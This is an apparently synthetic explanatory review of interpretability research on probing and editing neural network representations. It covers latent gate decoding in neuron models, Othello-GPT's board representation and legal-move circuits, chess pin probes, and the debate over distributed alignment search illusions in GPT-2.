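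After training, the researchers froze the network and fitted a cubic polynomial, with a ridge penalty, from z and V to the three gates. The cubic terms make this map more flexible than a linear probe.

### Four tests

The network's typical error in predicting responses fell from 0.632 of the responses' standard deviation with one latent number to 0.455 with three. Five training runs with three latent numbers gave almost identical errors (± 0.0004). The 0.455 is an average of two very different errors, 0.154 in voltage clamp and 0.755 in current clamp. The network predicted the right number of spikes in only 32% of test windows.

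The map recovered the gates with an average R² of 0.995 at three latent dimensions, on held-out recordings of the same kinds as in training. In one matched run, a network with a single latent dimension reached 0.937. One latent dimension and the voltage can't encode three independent gates, so the gates must be strongly correlated in these recordings.

**Transfer to new protocols.** The researchers then applied the same map, without refitting, to kinds of stimulus new to both the network and the map, such as voltage ramps instead of steps. The average R² fell to 0.378 with three latent numbers, but was 0.806 with five and 0.841 with six. The exact values depend on the ridge penalty and the training recipe. Another group of three-dimensional networks, trained with extra weight on fast changes, scored between 0.735 and 0.872 on the individual gates.

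**Agreement with the true rates of change.** The network's equations determine how fast z changes, and the map converts this into a rate of change for each decoded gate x̂ by the chain rule:

dx̂/dt = (∂x̂/∂z)(dz/dt) + (∂x̂/∂V)(dV/dt).

Zang and colleagues compared this with the rate from the Hodgkin–Huxley equations. The table lists R² for the fast gate m, and every column uses the same 39,616 moments in voltage clamp. Always guessing the average would score an R² of 0.

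| Latent numbers | m from the command voltage alone | m from the latent state alone | m from both | Rate of change of m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.976 | 0.650 | 0.992 | 0.271 |
| 5 | 0.976 | 0.826 | 0.994 | 0.303 |
| 6 | 0.976 | 0.922 | 0.994 | 0.109 |

The last figure is an average over five runs that varied widely (± 0.337). With three latent numbers, the rates for the slower gates agreed much better (R² of 0.90 for n and 0.74 for h).

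### How much the voltage predicts by itself

The column for the command voltage is the most important control. The experimenter sets this voltage, so a map that uses only the voltage contains no information from the network, yet it predicts m with an R² of 0.976. After a voltage step, m reaches its target within a fraction of a millisecond, so a table of m∞(V) is nearly right at most moments.

Adding the latent state to the voltage raises R² by only 0.016 to 0.018. This removes 67% to 77% of the squared error left by the voltage alone, so the latent state contains information about m. But reporting an R² of 0.99 without the voltage-only baseline would greatly overstate the latent state's contribution.

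The same baseline shows how a map can score high on the state while capturing none of the dynamics. All the moments in the table fall between voltage steps, when V is constant. A map that reads only V then gives a constant m, which implies a rate of change of zero, so its R² for the rate cannot exceed 0. The real gate keeps moving until it reaches its target, and the voltage alone doesn't show how far it has left to go. A researcher interested in the dynamics should therefore measure how much of the last 2.4% of the variance the latent state recovers.

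In current clamp, the map depends on the measured voltage. With three latent numbers, the latent state alone predicts the gate m with an R² of 0.045, and adding the measured voltage raises this to 0.894. When Zang and colleagues used the network's own predicted voltage instead, the R² was 0.410. Only this last figure measures how well m can be recovered while the network runs without new measurements.

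Because the map relies on voltage, it also produces impossible behaviour. When the command voltage jumps and z stays fixed, the decoded m typically jumps by 0.21 to 0.25, whereas the true m typically changes by 0.027 over one time step because a gate takes time to move.

### Why a small state error can ruin the rate

An exact identity relates the two kinds of error. Let x be the true gate, x̂ the decoded one and e = x̂ − x the state error. Let d be the rate of change that the network and map imply, and write f(x) = (x∞ − x)/τ for the true law. Adding and subtracting f(x̂) gives

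d − f(x) = [d − f(x̂)] + [f(x̂) − f(x)].

The target x∞ cancels in the second bracket:

f(x̂) − f(x) = (x∞ − x̂)/τ − (x∞ − x)/τ = −e/τ.

The error in the rate therefore equals the residual, d − f(x̂), minus the ratio of the state error to the time constant. The residual is the difference between the implied rate and the rate the true law gives at the decoded state.

Suppose the map overestimates both m and h by 0.02 at −65 millivolts, and the residual is zero. The error in the rate of change is then −0.02/0.24 = −0.083 per millisecond for m and −0.02/8.5 = −0.0024 per millisecond for h. The same error in the state produces an error in the dynamics about 35 times larger for m than for h.

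Fast gates also have larger true rates, so this factor overstates the difference in relative terms. But even for a single gate, the state error doesn't determine the error in the dynamics. Suppose the true m is 0.02 below its target, so that it is rising at 0.083 per millisecond, and consider two maps that both decode it as exactly on target:

- One map always reads 0.02 too high. Its decoded gate rises at the same rate as the real one, so the error in the rate is zero. The residual is +0.083 and cancels the state term, −0.083.
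- The other map looks up m∞(V). Its decoded gate does not move, and neither does a true gate that is on target, so the residual is zero. The state term remains, and the map misses the entire motion.

Zang and colleagues found both cancellation and reinforcement in their fitted maps. One comparison used only moments more than 2 milliseconds from any change in the command, where the maps recovered m with an R² above 0.999. Six of ten fits for networks with two current terms still had rate errors larger than half the typical true rate, compared with none of ten for networks with five. That is better than the result in the earlier table, but the comparison leaves out the 2 milliseconds in which nearly all of the change in a clamped m occurs.

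The failure in the main test was worst where m responds fastest. When m's time constant was below 0.16 milliseconds, the implied rate had almost no correlation with the true rate (0.03 to 0.06). At longer time constants the correlation was about 0.75, but the implied rates were still less than half the true size. The decoded value of m was equally accurate across all time constants.

### The network or the map?

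These scores depend on both the network and the fitted map, so a poor map could make correct dynamics look wrong. To check for this, Zang and colleagues replaced the network's latent state with the true gates, scrambled by a known, invertible formula, and fitted the same kind of map. The R² for the rate of m was 0.995 with a linear scrambling and 0.970 with a nonlinear one, so the procedure can detect the right law. But the maps in this control recovered m almost perfectly (0.9999 or better), which nearly eliminates the state term. A control with as much state error as the trained networks would have been a fairer comparison.

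Training the map to match the rates didn't close the gap either. In the main sweep, this lowered the gates' R² by 4 to 8 points, and the error in the rates was still 93% to 97% of the rates' typical size. Assuming that the gates never move would give an error of 100%.

The implied law also seems to have the wrong form. In the true equations, the rate of m depends only on m and V. For the trained networks, adding the other latent coordinates raised the R² of predictions of the implied rate by 0.15 to 0.16. For the scrambled true gates, it raised R² by only 0.004 to 0.024 when the simpler prediction was well fitted.

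The gap also appeared in networks without the built-in physics. S4D, a general-purpose sequence model, was the best predictor tested. A map could decode m from it with an R² of 0.993, but it scored 0.406 on m's rate of change. For a GRU, the figures were 0.991 and 0.205.

In another comparison, Zang and colleagues trained two versions of a model that learns explicit equations for its latent state, one with the experimenter's command in those equations and one without. On new protocols, the two versions recovered the gates about equally well, with an R² of 0.735 with the command and 0.740 without it. In voltage clamp, however, the R² for the learned rates was 0.628 with the command and −0.124 without it, a difference that measuring gate recovery alone would have missed.

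These results come from particular trained networks and fitted maps, in a simulation with fixed parameters. They do not prove that networks trained on such recordings must learn the wrong dynamics, or that no other map would reveal the right ones. When Zang and colleagues retrained some networks with time steps half as long, gate recovery improved but the gap remained.

### Recovering a state and recovering its update

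Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, state the general requirement. Let r convert a true state s into a latent state, let f be the true update after an action a, and let f̂ be the model's update. The model's dynamics are right if

f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

for every state and action. Updating the world and then encoding it must give the same result as encoding it and then updating the latent state. They separately require that different states have different encodings. A state probe bears on that second requirement and never uses f̂.

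They showed this with a simulated cart that has to swing up and balance a pole. They gave a planner the exact state but added noise to the updates it used for planning. Probes recovered the state perfectly at every noise level, but the planner performed worse as the noise increased.

A trained TD-MPC2 model, which had learned to control such simulations, similarly performed well and had a readable state without making accurate long-range predictions. It earned a reward of 865 when given one camera image at a time plus the true velocities, close to the 878 it earned with the full state. A nonlinear probe recovered the velocities with less than 2% of the error of a shuffled control. But the model's latent predictions 30 steps ahead had an R² of only 0.05.

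A model whose update rule leaves the state unchanged can still do well on state recovery. *world2vec* (2026) scores states and dynamics separately across 71 simulated systems and uses this rule as a baseline. With enough random variation in the true states, the baseline's median R² for linear state recovery reached about 0.8.

*Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States* (2026) compares learned activations with the estimates of a Kalman filter, a standard method that updates its estimate with each new measurement. As with Mess3, a close match doesn't show whether the model updates its last estimate, as the filter does, or recalculates each estimate from a window of past measurements. To find out, a researcher could change the stored estimate without changing the past measurements, then check whether the next estimate changes as the filter's rule predicts.

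## Othello: a board that can be read and edited, and the rules that remained unexplained

A transformer trained on lists of Othello moves never receives the board, but researchers can read the board from its activations. They can also edit the activations to change a single square, and the network then predicts the moves that would be legal on the changed board. Few results from probing and editing are as convincing. However, these results do not explain how the network works out the board from the moves, or how it gets from the board to the legal moves. Later studies have explained parts of both steps.

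### The game and the network

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc stays on its square for the rest of the game but can change colour many times, so its colour depends on the order of all the moves so far.

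In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It has eight layers, and each activation vector has 512 numbers. Each token names the square where a player put a disc, and the training data contain no colours, boards or rules. On new games, the network's top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

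Memorised games can't explain the model's low error rate. Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy of the model without any games that began with it, and the error rate was still only 0.02%.

### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Li and colleagues trained probes on Othello-GPT to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% error rate on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer reduced the error rate to 1.7%, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board nonlinearly.

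Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of the labels. When they relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" according to whose turn it was, a linear probe performed best of the three probes.

| Probe | Lowest accuracy at any layer | Highest accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
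| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's. Its colour therefore depends on whether two yes-or-no values match, the same problem that a linear probe could not solve on two bits. A linear probe can still find the empty squares, which make up about 53% of squares. A probe that identified all of these and guessed the colour of every disc would be right on 53 + 47/2 = 76.5% of squares, close to the accuracy of the linear probes for black and white.

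The untrained baseline in the second study is not much use because it scored about 35%, while always guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game scores 61.8%. Still, the probe was more than 99% accurate on games it had not seen, which leaves little doubt that the board is linearly decodable.

Linear probes can also read much of the board from a network's early layers. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe works even on an Othello-GPT with a single layer, so a network can evidently estimate much of the board without replaying the game move by move. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the search for a board representation to seven language models.

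### Changing one square

Because a nonlinear probe does not provide a single direction to edit along, Li and colleagues adjusted the activation in small steps until the probe classified a chosen disc as the other colour. They then compared the network's N most likely moves with the N legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal moves in the network's list and legal moves missing from it.

On 1,000 ordinary positions, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Each wrong move counts as two errors because it takes the place of a right one, so an average of 0.12 means about six wrong moves per 100 positions.

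Nanda and colleagues edited the model's representation of the board using only vector addition. Adding a probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to change a disc's colour cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and adding the "empty" direction to remove a disc cut them from 2.73 to 0.02.

These results are much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because the directions control the network's output. The probe for Mess3 was nearly perfect even though its directions hardly affected the output. The Othello test is also unusually demanding. The rules of the game determine in advance which moves each edit should make legal or illegal, and a general disturbance would not produce the right list. The network also could not have copied its answers for the unreachable positions from its training games.

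### Why one layer is not enough

Li and colleagues got their best results by repeating their edits at the last five layers, and Nanda and colleagues added their directions at every layer.

In one example, Li and colleagues changed the colour of the disc on C4 at a single layer, and a probe at the next layer read the original colour again. The edit affects only the stream at the latest move, so attention heads in later layers still read the unedited streams at earlier moves and can write the original colour back.

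For example, suppose a negative coordinate means "yours", and each of five layers lowers a square's coordinate by 1, taking it from 0 to −5. Adding 3 once leaves it at −2, so the disc still reads as "yours". Adding 3 after every layer brings it to +10.

Nanda and colleagues suggest two explanations. Later layers may use information that earlier layers left in the residual stream, or they may compensate for damage, as later layers do in other language models. In either case, repeated edits show that the combined change controls the answer, but not which layer reads the square.

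### Empty squares, flipped discs and end games

In the blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes the remaining work as finding the many early circuits that together compute the board and the many late circuits that use it.

Nanda and colleagues largely explained how the network identifies empty squares. Attention heads in the first layer copy earlier moves to the current position. For each square, the researchers calculated the vector that a head writes when someone has played there. This vector pointed almost opposite to the probe's "empty" direction, with an average cosine of −0.862. A probe for whether a square was empty scored 76.8% before these heads and 98.9% just after them.

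Colours are harder because each flip depends on earlier ones. Replaying the game one move at a time would take up to 60 steps, and the network has only eight layers. Nanda and colleagues found heads that attend only to one player's moves, and a direction for discs flipped by the latest move. Subtracting this direction for a flipped disc reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49. These findings are useful, but they don't show how the network determines which discs to flip.

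If the network computes legal moves from a finished board, the board should be complete at an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues found the earliest layer at which the probes got all 64 squares right, and the earliest layer at which the logit lens ranked all the legal moves at the top. But from about move 30 onward, the legal moves were sometimes complete at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on.

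Requiring all 64 squares to be right is strict, and the probes become less accurate late in the game. But the pattern remained when the researchers required only 90% of the squares to be right, or only those that make some move legal. They suggest that the network may use a shortcut. Late in the game, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so the network may not need the whole board to find one.

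Edits still worked in these positions, cutting errors from 1.99 to 0.11. A successful edit therefore shows that the board can determine the network's answer, even at a stage of the game when the network may often compute it another way.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) distinguishes causal representations, which determine some aspect of the output, from causally complete ones, which determine all of it. The paper describes Othello-GPT as having a board representation and also using "brittle heuristics", so its board representation is causal but not causally complete.

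### Neurons that detect lines of discs

A 2024 interim report by researchers in a training programme under Nanda examined how the network computes the board and how it then uses it. They guessed that the network has learned a "bag of heuristics", meaning many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board. Their evidence is strongest for the step from the board to legal moves.

*othello gpt 1* (2025), a blog post, describes one such neuron in layer 5 (most work on Othello-GPT numbers the layers from 0 to 7). The neuron is strongly active when F2 is empty, F3 is "yours" and F4 is "mine", and its output raises the score for playing F2. A single MLP neuron can check all three conditions. If each condition adds 1 to the neuron's weighted sum when it holds, and the neuron subtracts 2 before setting negative results to zero, its output is positive only when all three hold.

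The 2024 report counted 1,036 lines that can make a move legal, each consisting of an empty square, one or more "yours" discs and a "mine" disc. The researchers treated every MLP neuron as a detector that is either on or off, and compared it with 60,000 board positions. They found 610 neurons that matched a group of lines with an F1 score above 0.99. F1 is high only if a detector has few false alarms and few misses. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 that were each tied to a single move covered 75.2% of the lines at this threshold. Coverage rose to 90.6% when the threshold was lowered to 0.9 and neurons no longer had to be tied to a single move.

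These percentages may understate the coverage, because 76 of the 1,036 lines require one of the four centre squares to be empty, which never happens. If the percentages are shares of all 1,036 lines, the neurons cover about 81% and 98% of the 960 that can occur.

Coverage doesn't show how much the network relies on these neurons. Ablating a matching neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average, though the probabilities of other squares changed by 0.03%. A small effect is unsurprising if several neurons detect the same line. In the last layer, ablation raised the move's probability by an average of 15%, so neurons there suppress legal moves. The researchers think this helps even out the probabilities, since every legal move was equally likely in the training games.

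*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) automated the search by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained more than 70% of the variance in activation. Replacing well-predicted neurons with their trees' outputs kept the network's accuracy high, while removing the neurons reduced it sharply.

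They also tested whether the neurons are specific to the lines that the trees describe. For each square, they chose two lines that make a move there legal and set the neurons for one line to zero. They then measured the effect in positions that contained only that line and in positions that contained only the other.

| | Line whose neurons they removed | Other line |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop in the move's probability | 0.057 | 0.031 |
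| Move falls below 10% of its original probability | 28.7% of positions | 9.4% of positions |
| Move falls below 1% of its original probability | 5.8% of positions | 1.5% of positions |

The effect is selective, but less so than the paper's summary suggests. The summary reports damage 5 to 10 times greater than for the control lines, but the average drop in probability was less than twice the drop for those lines. The tenfold figure comes from the strictest threshold, after the researchers had excluded 12 squares near the centre where the method worked badly.

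In most positions, the move also kept more than a tenth of its probability after Singh and colleagues removed its neurons. They conclude that they are missing other mechanisms. Some of the gap may come from the trees, because four questions cannot fully describe a long line of discs.

### How moves become colours

The 2024 report gives less evidence on colours. Its main example comes from a case study, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, which traces one rule in the first two layers. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 have discs, the rule pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is often right, because a disc on A4 may have trapped the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4. But the rule also applies in some positions where B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers then have to correct the result. The case study suggests that the network combines many such rules to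 compute the board, but does not test this.

*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a 2025 post based on a bachelor's thesis, proposes that attention computes more of the board state. In this account, attention heads copy each disc's colour from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. A disc that was "mine" one move ago is "yours" now, so heads reading positions an odd number of moves back have to swap the two. The result is a kind of weighted average, which can correct a mistake from the previous move. The author calls this account a rough approximation; it predicted, with 81.8% accuracy, the colours that a probe reads from the attention layers' real output.

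The post also tests whether individual neurons then flip the right discs. The author defined rules by an end square, a direction and the number of discs to flip, and found neurons that seemed to match many of them. For each move, the author set every neuron to its average value except those matching the rules that applied. If the neurons implement the rules, the right discs should still flip. But the result was no better than setting all the neurons to their averages, except in later layers, where so many neurons matched that few were set to their averages.

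The author calls this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons perform interpretable rules, but notes that the test covered one narrow set of rules and that the code may contain a bug. The test concerns flips, so it doesn't weaken the evidence for neurons that detect lines for legal moves.

Another result in the post complicates the account of legal moves. The author removed what layers 1 to 6 had written to the stream before the last MLP, keeping only the stream after layer 0 and the output of the last attention layer. The network's top choice was then illegal only 0.061% of the time, compared with 0.007% normally. So the line detectors in layers 5 and 6 can't matter mainly by adding directly to the final scores. Much of what the network needs from those layers must pass through the last attention layer.

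Readers of the 2024 report questioned whether a bag of local rules is an alternative to an algorithm. One compared the network to a circuit that adds numbers in a fixed number of steps, with each unit performing a trivial logical operation. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also makes a long series of local checks. If a parallel machine made all those checks at once, they could look like unrelated rules even though a short program generated them.

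This reply is persuasive for legal moves. All 1,036 lines follow from one rule that varies only in the starting square, the direction and the number of trapped discs. A network without loops has to check many lines at once even if it applies that rule perfectly.

It is less persuasive for colours. The A4 rule is wrong on some boards, and nobody has found a short description that generates both rules of this kind and the later corrections. Another reader pointed out that the network may have no better option, because at any layer it can use only what earlier layers computed about previous moves, so it can't start from the finished board of the previous move.

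### The same board after different games

A network that computes the board should treat two games alike if they lead to the same position with the same player to move. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests this without a probe. One test checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after two sequences that reach the same state. A second checks whether the network distinguishes sequences that reach different states.

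A model can make legal moves without tracking the board. Their example is a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 discs high. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, yet it makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

Othello-GPT does well on the tests when trained on random games, but not when trained on championship games. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) summarises the result. The championship version accepts a move after one opening and rejects it after another that leads to the same board. It also produces mostly invalid games when even a small fraction of its moves are replaced with other legal ones. Cao and colleagues take this to show that the board can be decoded almost perfectly from a network that relies on memorised patterns. In the original study, though, the best nonlinear probe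 on a championship-trained network was wrong 9.4% of the time, so its board was noticeably harder to decode than that of the network trained on random games.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how Othello networks generalise. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the networks further on a few labelled games, and looked at their predictions for other games. If a network generalises by board, it should give the same label to games that reach the same board. Instead, the networks tended to group boards by their legal next moves, even when the boards differed.

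This test changes the network's weights, so it measures what the network learns easily, which may differ from what it computed before. Probes also can't show whether the network relies on the full board or on the set of legal moves, because both can be readable.

In their other experiments, Cao and colleagues studied three kinds of illegal move: moves onto occupied squares, moves that trap no discs, and moves that would be legal only for the other player. Linear probes separated legal from illegal moves and distinguished the three kinds. The first result is unsurprising, since the network's task is to predict legal moves. Another detector needs no labels and uses how far the activation moves from one turn to the next. Its AUROC was about 0.68, or 0.75 when the researchers measured the distance in a sparse autoencoder's features. They have not yet tested whether editing these activations makes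 the network break a rule.

### Two sets of rules in one network

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) came closer to a circuit by asking a narrower question. They trained one network on a mixture of standard Othello and a variant in which a move flips only the outermost two discs in a trapped line. The same opening moves are often legal in both games but produce different boards, so the network has to estimate which game is being played.

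A probe's reading of the game first rose sharply after the layer-4 MLP, and rose most after attention in layer 5. Switching off the MLP lowered the reading by 3.97. Switching off one layer-5 head lowered it by 1.77, compared with 0.17 for the next most important head. The MLP's output along the probe directions was large for squares where the two games imply different discs (2.16 on average) and close to zero for the other squares.

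Chawla and colleagues then steered these components in openings that were legal in both games. They measured how the model divided probability between moves legal only in standard Othello and moves legal only in the variant. Standard Othello's share was 0.48 before steering. It rose to 0.68 when they steered towards standard Othello and fell to 0.01 when they steered towards the variant. Steering the second-ranked head, their control, did not change the share.

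Switching off the whole circuit reduced the total probability on legal moves only slightly, from 0.999 to 0.964, but raised the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game from 0.0001 to 0.0115. This account shows which components write and pass on the signal, what the signal contains and how much depends on it. It explains how the network chooses between two sets of rules, but we still don't know how the network carries out the flips under either set.

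The study also shows that a successful edit is weak evidence about the exact direction. In another network, trained on standard Othello and a second game in which players remove trapped discs, the probe directions for the two games had an average cosine of about 0.67. Yet the standard game's directions edited the second game's boards nearly as well as the second game's own directions did. These edits were applied at all eight layers, which Chawla and colleagues warn may be more intervention than necessary.

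### A placebo direction in chess

Researchers can also read and edit the board in chess networks. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, edits based on linear probes succeeded 88% of the time, judged by the probability the network gave to legal moves. Edits based on sparse autoencoders succeeded 41% of the time.

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) tests a 270-million-parameter chess transformer for a more abstract concept, the absolute pin, in which moving a piece would expose its own king to attack. A linear probe on the network's activations detected pins better than probes trained on piece positions alone, on an untrained network's activations or with random labels. Editing activations along the pin direction changed the network's estimate of how good a move was. If the only comparison were a random direction,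 this would look like good evidence that the network uses pins to evaluate positions.

The study added a placebo direction for the broader concept of a king standing in line with a rook, bishop or queen. This alignment is part of every absolute pin but often occurs without one. An edit of the same size along the placebo direction had a larger effect than the pin edit, although the two directions were nearly perpendicular. The response to the pin edit therefore can't be taken as specific to pins.

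The edits also rarely changed the move the network recommended, though they often moved its estimate into a different range. In both this network and a smaller one with 9 million parameters, the probe read pins best at a different layer from the one where patching had the largest effect.

The main Othello experiments compared their edits with no edit, and have no reported placebo, such as changing a neighbouring square instead. Their measure of success makes up for much of this, because changing the wrong square would usually make the wrong moves legal. A chess network's estimate of a position would be a less specific measure, since many different disturbances could shift it.

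## Names and sentiment in language models: when an edited direction does more than the network does

An edit along a single learned direction can change a language model's answer more than replacing the whole activation does, and it sometimes works even where replacing the whole activation has no effect. A large effect therefore shows what an edit can make a network do, but not necessarily what the network does on ordinary inputs. This is a particular concern for distributed alignment search (DAS), because it chooses its direction by the effect of the edit. The Mess3 and birth-year experiments used DAS as their causal reference, and ridge probes roughly agreed with it.

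### Two tasks and a learned direction

In the indirect-object task, a model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model from 2019, gives the right name a higher score than the repeated one on more than 99% of such prompts. In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues identified the attention heads responsible. Heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) write a signal at the last word that depends on whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it to the output.

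In the sentiment task, the model reads a short film review that ends with "This movie is", and researchers compare its scores for "great" and "terrible". Each positive review has a negative counterpart with a different adjective and verb.

DAS looks for a direction that carries a variable, such as the position of the repeated name:

1. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm that contains the variable. Here it might be "find out whether the repeated name came first or second, then answer with the other name".

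2. For a base prompt and a source prompt, the researcher works out what the algorithm would answer on the base prompt if the variable had its value from the source. If the base begins "Mary and John" and the source "John and Mary", the answer changes from Mary to John.

3. Starting from a random direction v, the computer makes the interchange along v, then adjusts v by gradient descent to make the algorithm's answer more likely. The network's weights stay fixed.

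4. The researcher tests v on new pairs. Interchange accuracy is the share of pairs on which the edited network gives the algorithm's answer.

Interchange accuracy doesn't count changes too small to flip an answer. A finer measure is the percentage by which an edit lowers the logit difference, which is the correct name's score minus the repeated name's score. In GPT-2 Small this difference averages about 3.5, which means odds of about 33 to 1 for the correct name over the repeated one. Lowering it from 3.5 to 1.75 is a 50% decrease. At 100% the two names are tied, and above 100% the repeated name has the higher score.

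### Opening a dormant pathway

An edit along v can change the answer only if the two prompts' activations differ along v and later layers respond to changes along v. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that v can combine two unrelated directions, one with each property.

Let c be a disconnected direction, along which the activations differ but which later layers ignore. Let d be a dormant direction, to which later layers would respond but along which the activations never differ. Both have length 1 and they are perpendicular. Now take v = (c + d)/√2. If the source differs from the base by an amount a along c, it differs by a/√2 along v, so the interchange adds

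(a/√2)v = (a/2)c + (a/2)d.

Of the two terms, only the second affects later layers. The edit moves the activation along d, which changing the prompt never does.

For example, suppose the activation is (x, 0) and the output is twice the second number, so the output is always 0. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction (1, 1)/√2 adds (2, 2), which gives (3, 2) and an output of 4. Replacing the whole activation gives (5, 0), and the output stays at 0.

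MLP layers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP computes 3,072 hidden numbers and multiplies them by a matrix to get the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation therefore have no effect on the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on the hidden activation of the layer-8 MLP, which lies between the heads that write the position signal and the heads that use it. Wang's group had found no significant contribution from this MLP. For comparison, Makelov's group also ran DAS on the residual stream just after layer 8.

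| Patch at the last word, layer 8 | Decrease in logit difference | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that the output matrix reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part that the output matrix ignores | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |

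Patching the whole MLP slightly increased GPT-2's logit difference between the right and wrong names, while patching one direction inside it cut the difference by almost half. Most of that reduction disappears without the ignored part of the direction, although this part has no effect by itself. The derivation predicts this pattern. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the test prompts used new names, objects and sentence templates. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect does not depend on anything the MLP has learned.

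The evidence for the residual-stream direction is much better. It has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that the name-copying heads' attention is most sensitive to, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The edit still produces a decrease of 127.5% after the part of the direction that those heads can't read is removed. The heads in layers 7 and 8 also write to this direction. The researchers know which components write the signal and which read it, so they don't have to rely on the edit alone.

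They found the same mismatch in factual recall. In GPT-2 XL, a larger model, patching a direction in an MLP layer could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", while patching the layer's whole activation had a negligible effect. They also proved that patching a direction corresponds to a small permanent change in the MLP's weights, similar to the changes researchers use to edit facts. This may explain the earlier finding that fact edits succeed even in layers where patching finds no sign of the fact. A successful edit to a layer's weights doesn't show that the model stored the fact there.

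### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called these effects an "interpretability illusion". Several of the developers of DAS objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They argue that the effects are real features of how a network's representations are arranged, and that a good method should find them.

Wu and colleagues' main technical argument is that the test for the illusion also rejects sound directions. They use a three-unit network from the original paper, whose hidden activation is (x, 0, x) and whose output is twice the second number plus the third. The third unit carries x to the output, so its direction is sound. The part of that direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patched from x = 5 into x = 1 with this vector, the output rose from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so 80%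 of the effect was lost.

This calculation puts a vector of length 0.45 into a formula that requires a length of 1. With the length corrected, the edit adds (0, 1.6, 0.8), the output is 5 and none of the effect is lost. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code makes this correction, but they expect it to increase the loss. The test still fails in this network, because the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also keeps its full effect. With only one output number, the readable part of any direction points along the output weights, so the test can't distinguish good directions from bad ones. GPT-2's MLP has 768 output numbers, and the fall from 46.7% to 13.5% is informative there.

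They also argue that an interchange accuracy of 4.2%, in a model that gets about 92% of prompts right, means that DAS found nothing, and that the decrease in logit difference exaggerates the result. If an edit lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50% but the answer doesn't change. That is true of near-ties, but GPT-2 starts from average odds of about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% decrease in logit difference would reduce these to about 6.5 to 1. This is a large effect for one direction in a component that normally contributes nothing. Still, the low accuracy is a good reason not to describe this direction as the place where GPT-2 represents name position, and the original paper also concluded that it should not be described that way.

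Their criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to produce the source prompt's answer, and may not work for other facts. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about DAS when it is trained on many examples and tested on new ones, as Makelov and colleagues did for the name task.

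The deepest disagreement is about which units of a network are meaningful. Wu and colleagues note that rotating the small network's three hidden units turns its calculation into x − x + x. In these coordinates, the misleading direction carries a real copy of x, which another direction normally cancels. Both descriptions are arithmetically correct. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the small network, but reply that the corresponding rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, which seem to do different jobs. They also doubt that strong contributions would cancel almost exactly in every MLP between two communicating components. Linear algebra implies that all of these MLPs have a misleading direction, even with random weights, so Makelov and colleagues' explanation seems more likely.

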